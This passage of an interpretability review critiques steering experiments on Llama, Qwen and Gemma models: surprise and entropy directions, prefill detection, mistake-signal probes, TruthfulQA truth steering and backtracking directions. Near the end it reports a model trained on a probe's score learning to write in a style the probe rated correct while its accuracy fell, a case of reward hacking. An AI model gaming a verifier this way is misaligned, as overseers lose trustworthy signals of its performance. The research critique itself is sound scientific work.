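which is zero if one token has all the probability and 0.69 nats if two tokens have half each. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.) One possible explanation is that the model registers how surprising each incoming token is and becomes more confident when tokens arrive as predicted.

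They first tested this without changing the activations. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a fixed context, measured the entropy H of its prediction, appended one token from that prediction, and measured the entropy H' of the next prediction. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the most probable to quite unlikely ones. For contexts, they used 20 chat prompts with the instruct model, which was trained to act as an assistant, and 50 web passages with both the instruct model and the base model.

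If a model samples its own tokens, their surprise S averages out at exactly H, so S − H is the excess surprise. The change in entropy, ΔH = H' − H, followed an approximately straight line:

ΔH/H ≈ a·(S − H)/H + β.

For example, with the invented constants H = 1, a = 0.2 and β = 0, a token with a surprise of 3 raises the entropy to 1.4, and one with a surprise of 0.5 lowers it to 0.9. The fitted slope a was similar in all three conditions. The intercept β was near zero for web text but strongly negative for chat, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. In the chat condition, the appended token was the first word of the reply, so part of that fall may come from settling how the reply begins.

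This relation can't show that the model responds to surprise itself, because a different token also changes the meaning of the text. After one chat prompt, the options included "were", "lived" and "built", and each allows a different range of continuations. Steering avoids this problem because it doesn't change the text.

For directions, they used the average activations at each level of surprise. If c is the average for one level, or bin, and m is the average over all of them, the steered state is

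h' = h + ½(c − m).

They applied this push across layers 0 to 39, in ten contexts for each level of starting entropy. Pushing towards high-surprise bins raised the entropy of the model's next prediction, and pushing towards low-surprise bins lowered it. Over a range of bins comparable to the one in their later entropy test, the entropy changed by roughly the bin's own value. The direction and size of the effect therefore depend on the target bin, which would be unlikely if the push were only causing general damage. The effect also fits the role of a surprise signal, since a forecaster who has just been surprised has good reason to spread the next prediction more widely.

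The size of the push is harder to judge. Half of one displacement is a natural amount at a single layer, but the residual stream carries each push forward, so 40 pushes could add up to far more surprise than any real token causes.

Asvin G. and Lindsey report no random-direction control, but an appendix contains a more interesting comparison. They had also found an orderly set of averages for the entropy of the next prediction, again while the instruct model was writing its own text. Steering towards these averages barely changed the output's entropy, which moved by 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text across bins running from 0 to 0.93 nats. The slopes of output entropy against the bin's value were 0.011 and 0.035, where a slope of 1 would mean that the output followed the steering.

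This weak response makes the surprise result more impressive, since it shows that moving the activations along a decodable curve doesn't always change the output. But the two experiments weren't matched. The entropy experiment pushed the activations by 1.5 displacements in each of layers 4 to 20. If pushes add up across layers, the total is 25.5 displacements, compared with 20 for surprise, so the null result probably isn't due to too small a push. However, the surprise experiment also covered layers 21 to 39, where pushing along the entropy directions might have changed the output too.

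Steering towards high surprise might also raise entropy because the model carries earlier uncertainty forward, without comparing the token with its prediction. Surprising tokens mostly turn up where the model was already uncertain, so the high-surprise averages probably contain a trace of that uncertainty. The inert directions don't rule this out, because they concerned the coming prediction and not the previous one. The researchers computed averages for excess surprise, S − H, and steering along those would be a better test. They could also remove the surprise directions and repeat the token experiment. A smaller slope a would show that the model's ordinary response to surprising tokens passes through the signal they steered. They say it remains unclear how the representation of surprise changes the entropy.

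The same study found a behaviour that doesn't depend on these directions. The researchers told Llama that they might have written the start of its answer, and asked it afterwards to judge whether they had. In one case the prompt was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the inserted opening was "Haggis is". In five subject areas, Llama gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the stored attention data for the user's prompt with data from a prompt that asked about haggis (or the matching topic). The probability dropped below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, so Llama seems to compare the answer with the prompt when it gives its verdict.

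To test whether surprise was involved, they split the effect of the replacement into a part inside the space spanned by all their entropy and surprise averages and a part outside it. Adding only the inside part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the outside part reproduced the whole effect. The information that changed Llama's report was therefore not in the surprise signal, although an unexpected opening is the kind of event that signal should mark. A more direct test would be to raise the surprise signal during an ordinary answer and see whether Llama starts to report an insertion.

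### Testing the claim that a mistake signal is not causal

Yuan and colleagues concluded that the error signal they had found in mathematical reasoning was "diagnostic, not causal", because none of their four attempts to use it to get better answers helped much. Their probe for Qwen2.5-3B, which had an AUROC of 0.95, tracked more than difficulty. On 18 problems that the model solved only some of the time, the probe gave wrong solutions an average score of 0.48 and right ones 0.28. The confidence ratings were much less informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 after wrong solutions and 4.87 after right ones.

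Two of the four attempts can't test whether the model uses the signal. In one, the researchers rather than the model acted on the signal. They sampled up to 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the lowest probe score. With 12 samples from the 3B model, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.

In the other, they asked the model to review its solution and correct any errors. Accuracy fell from 60% to 57% when they always asked, and rose to 61% when they asked only after solutions that were wrong. They did not alter any activations here either. Even with perfect knowledge of which solutions were wrong, asking the model to try again raised accuracy by only one percentage point. A model with a working mistake signal might do no better, so accuracy is a poor way to detect the effects of such a signal.

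The patching experiment did change activations. The researchers took the hidden state from a right solution and mixed it into the generation of a new one:

h' = (1 − α)h_wrong + αh_correct.

With an equal mixture, accuracy dropped from 65% to 0% for the 3B model and from 33% to 7% for the 7B model. Replacing the state entirely did less harm, leaving accuracy at 35% for the 3B model and 33% for the 7B model, as expected if averaging states from two different texts produces one that fits neither. The intervention changed everything else in the hidden state along with the mistake signal, so we can learn very little about mistakes from the drop in accuracy.

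A more selective edit in the same set of results subtracted only the error direction, and the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. The researchers don't discuss this increase, which is probably due to chance. All the 7B accuracies in that experiment are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, which would mean that correct answers rose from five to seven. But a sample that small can't show that the edit had no effect either.

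That leaves the steering experiment, which is the most relevant. They took the probe's weights, scaled them to length 1 to give a direction ŵ, and changed the activations during generation to

h' = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ.

The formula multiplies the component along ŵ by 1 − α, so the size of the change depends on the signal already present, unlike in the usual form of steering. At α = 1 it removes the component, which is an ablation. Above 1 it reverses the component, and at α = 8 the reversed component is seven times as large as the original.

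| α | Component along ŵ, if it starts at 3 | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 53% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 56% | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 55% | 61% |
| 2 | −3 | 55% | 62% |
| 5 | −12 | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | −21 | 47% | 64% |

If each accuracy comes from the 200 evaluation problems, its standard error is about 3.5 points, so most of these differences are no larger than chance would produce. The ablation at α = 1 is decent evidence that the models don't need this direction to solve the problems. The other rows are harder to interpret because the intervention multiplies the component. Suppose the component is 2 in a solution that is going wrong and −2 in one that is going well. At α = 2 these values swap, so the intervention removes the error signal from the first solution and adds one to the second.

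The edit may not have removed the signal the probe measures. Yuan and colleagues fitted the probe to standardised activations, dividing each by its standard deviation, but the simplified code they print applies the resulting weights to raw activations. Suppose two activations have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the probe weights them equally after standardising. If their raw, centred values are 1 and 10, the probe's output is 1 + 1 = 2. Projecting the direction (1, 1)/√2 out of the raw values leaves −4.5 and 4.5, which changes the probe's output to about −4. If the full experiment worked the same way, the ablation changed the signal without deleting it.

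The direction also came from the wrong moment for influencing reasoning in progress, because the probe learned from the last token of finished solutions. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared directions read at different points while keeping the steering method the same. Their targets included writing in a certain style, mentioning a given subject and refusing requests. Directions from the last token of a prompt, just before the model began to respond, succeeded 48% of the time on average across three models, compared with 20% for directions averaged over answers that already displayed the behaviour. The study didn't cover mistakes, but a direction learned from completed solutions may be similarly ineffective at steering one that the model is still writing.

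A more basic problem is that turning down a mistake signal shouldn't improve reasoning, because a model that uses the signal would then miss more of its mistakes. Yuan and colleagues compare their signal to a thermometer, which can't cure a fever. But a nurse can act on the reading, and the model uses the signal if some part of it does the same. The team measured accuracy after their interventions, but not whether the model hedged, rechecked a step or lowered its confidence rating.

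Some evidence suggests that this signal has at most a weak influence on the models. They hedged in at most 1% of the solutions examined, and the gap in their confidence ratings was small. By contrast, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's judgments of its own trivia answers did depend on a state that carried an evaluation of the answer. But they had prompted Gemma for a verdict, which the evaluation could affect, whereas in the mathematics experiments the models were only completing solutions.

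A fairer test would raise the signal halfway through a correct solution, by about as much as it normally differs between correct and incorrect solutions, and count how often the model rechecks its work. Until someone runs this test, the evidence shows only that suppressing one direction, taken from the end of finished solutions, made little difference to how many problems two Qwen models solved. That doesn't establish that the signal has no causal role.

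### Steering towards true answers

In a different setting, steering along a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones did change how many questions models got right. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They showed models a right and a wrong answer to each question and trained probes on the activations at the final token. For Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, the best probe, at layer 20, had an AUROC of 0.94.

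They computed a direction from 200 questions and steered the model on the other 617, adding the direction at every token. Each unit of α was 5% of the average activation's length, so the strongest push, at α = 5, was a quarter of that length. Without steering, 56% of Qwen's answers were wrong. This rose to 61% at α = −5 and fell to 52% at α = 5, with a steady trend in between. They then tested five more models. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate fell between the strongest push towards "wrong" and the strongest push towards "right".

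| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Random direction, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The control in the last column is a random direction with any overlap with the learned direction removed. Random directions in thousands of dimensions hardly overlap with the learned one, so this control is nearly the same as the plain random one. Both Qwen models and the smallest Llama show a clear effect. Gemma doesn't, because the random pushes moved its error rate by at least as much as the learned one. Cho and colleagues report a "specificity" of 7.3 points for Gemma, but this comes from subtracting −4.5 from 2.8, which counts the harm done by the control as a success for the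 learned direction.

The keyword scoring is also rough. It counted an answer as right if the answer shared more words with the reference right answers than with the wrong ones. Many right answers in TruthfulQA deny a popular belief, so steering that only made a model sound more sceptical could improve its score. On 300 of Qwen's answers, keyword scoring often differed from a language model's judgments.

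If the gains are real, they show that later layers respond to the direction, but not in the way expected of a mistake signal. The steering pushed the model towards "this is right" before and during its answer. If the model had used this as a signal about its own work, it should have corrected itself less. Instead it gave more right answers, as if the push had specified what kind of answer to produce. The direction may affect the choice between a true statement and a popular one without signalling that anything has gone wrong.

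Cho and colleagues also describe the direction as necessary, because deleting it reduced detection to chance. That experiment used stored activations and measured how well a classifier could then tell right answers from wrong ones. It shows that detection depends on the direction, but it didn't test how a model answers questions without it. Their estimate that the causal signal occupies at most five dimensions has the same limitation, because the interventions behind it tried to change a classifier's prediction rather than a model's output.

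### Readers created by training

Whether a direction affects behaviour can depend on training that happened after the direction formed. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies backtracking, in which a model breaks off a line of reasoning and tries another, often with the word "Wait". It compares the base model Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version that DeepSeek trained further on worked reasoning.

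They had the reasoning model solve 300 problems and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences in which it backtracked. To find a direction, they averaged layer 10 activations from 13 to 8 tokens before each of these sentences and subtracted a general average. They did this with the reasoning model's activations and again with the base model's activations on the same text. The two directions were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74. The base model's activations therefore already distinguished the text that comes just before backtracking.

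Adding either direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, but adding either to the base model did not. Training seems to have left the signal largely unchanged and created a mechanism that causes backtracking in response to it. A researcher who had steered only the base model would have concluded that the direction was inert.

The direction doesn't cause backtracking simply by making the word "Wait" more likely at the output. Ward and colleagues multiplied the base model's direction by the weights that turn final activations into token scores, and found no significant boost for "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did boost these words but were worse at causing backtracking. The layer 10 direction was also better at causing backtracking than several controls, including directions for other kinds of reasoning step and the average activation.

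Random noise was a less reassuring control because it also made the model output "Wait" more often, though not as often as the learned direction did. The researchers do not explain why. Noise may cause real mistakes, which the model then detects. If so, noise is not a neutral control for an error signal, because a network with a good error detector should respond to many kinds of disturbance. An experimenter would have to check whether the steps before each "Wait" were actually wrong.

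It isn't clear that the direction is a mistake signal. It is active during much of the model's ordinary reasoning, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is inactive or carries on when it is active. Steering also had little effect unless it was at least moderately strong. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several cues that together trigger backtracking. Their word count is also an imperfect measure of backtracking. GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking without steering, but only about 48% under strong steering. When the researchers judged such sentences themselves, they classified about 83% as backtracking. Some of the extra "waits" may be a verbal habit with no backtracking behind it. Connecting the direction with error would first require showing that it is stronger after wrong steps than after right ones.

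Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford, report that steering along a probe's direction began to affect accuracy after training rewarded the probe's score. The probe read a small Qwen model that combines given numbers to reach a target. At the end of the model's reasoning, it predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.98. Steering along the probe's direction on 97 problems changed accuracy by between −7 and +2 points relative to a random direction, with no consistent pattern. They then trained the model further with the probe's score as the reward. The score rose to 0.99 while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%, because the model learned to write in the orderly style that the probe scored as likely to be right. After that training, steering along the same direction gave accuracy 8 points higher than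 steering along a random one.

This is weak evidence that the rewarded direction had become causal. With about 100 problems, a difference of 8 points is less than one and a half standard errors. Most of the difference came from the control, since the random push lowered accuracy from 24% to 17% while the probe's direction raised it only to 25%. With a push twice as large, the probe's direction did 5 points worse than the random one. Each push was also at least half as long as the activation vector, far beyond any natural change. Another direction related to correctness, which training had not rewarded, showed no effect, as Yeung and Ramaswamy had hoped, but with samples this small that contrast is unreliable too. There is also less reason than in the backtracking case to expect that some part of the network uses the signal. DeepSeek's training examples showed the model when to change course,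 whereas this training rewarded the model for producing the signal, whether or not anything in the network responded to it.
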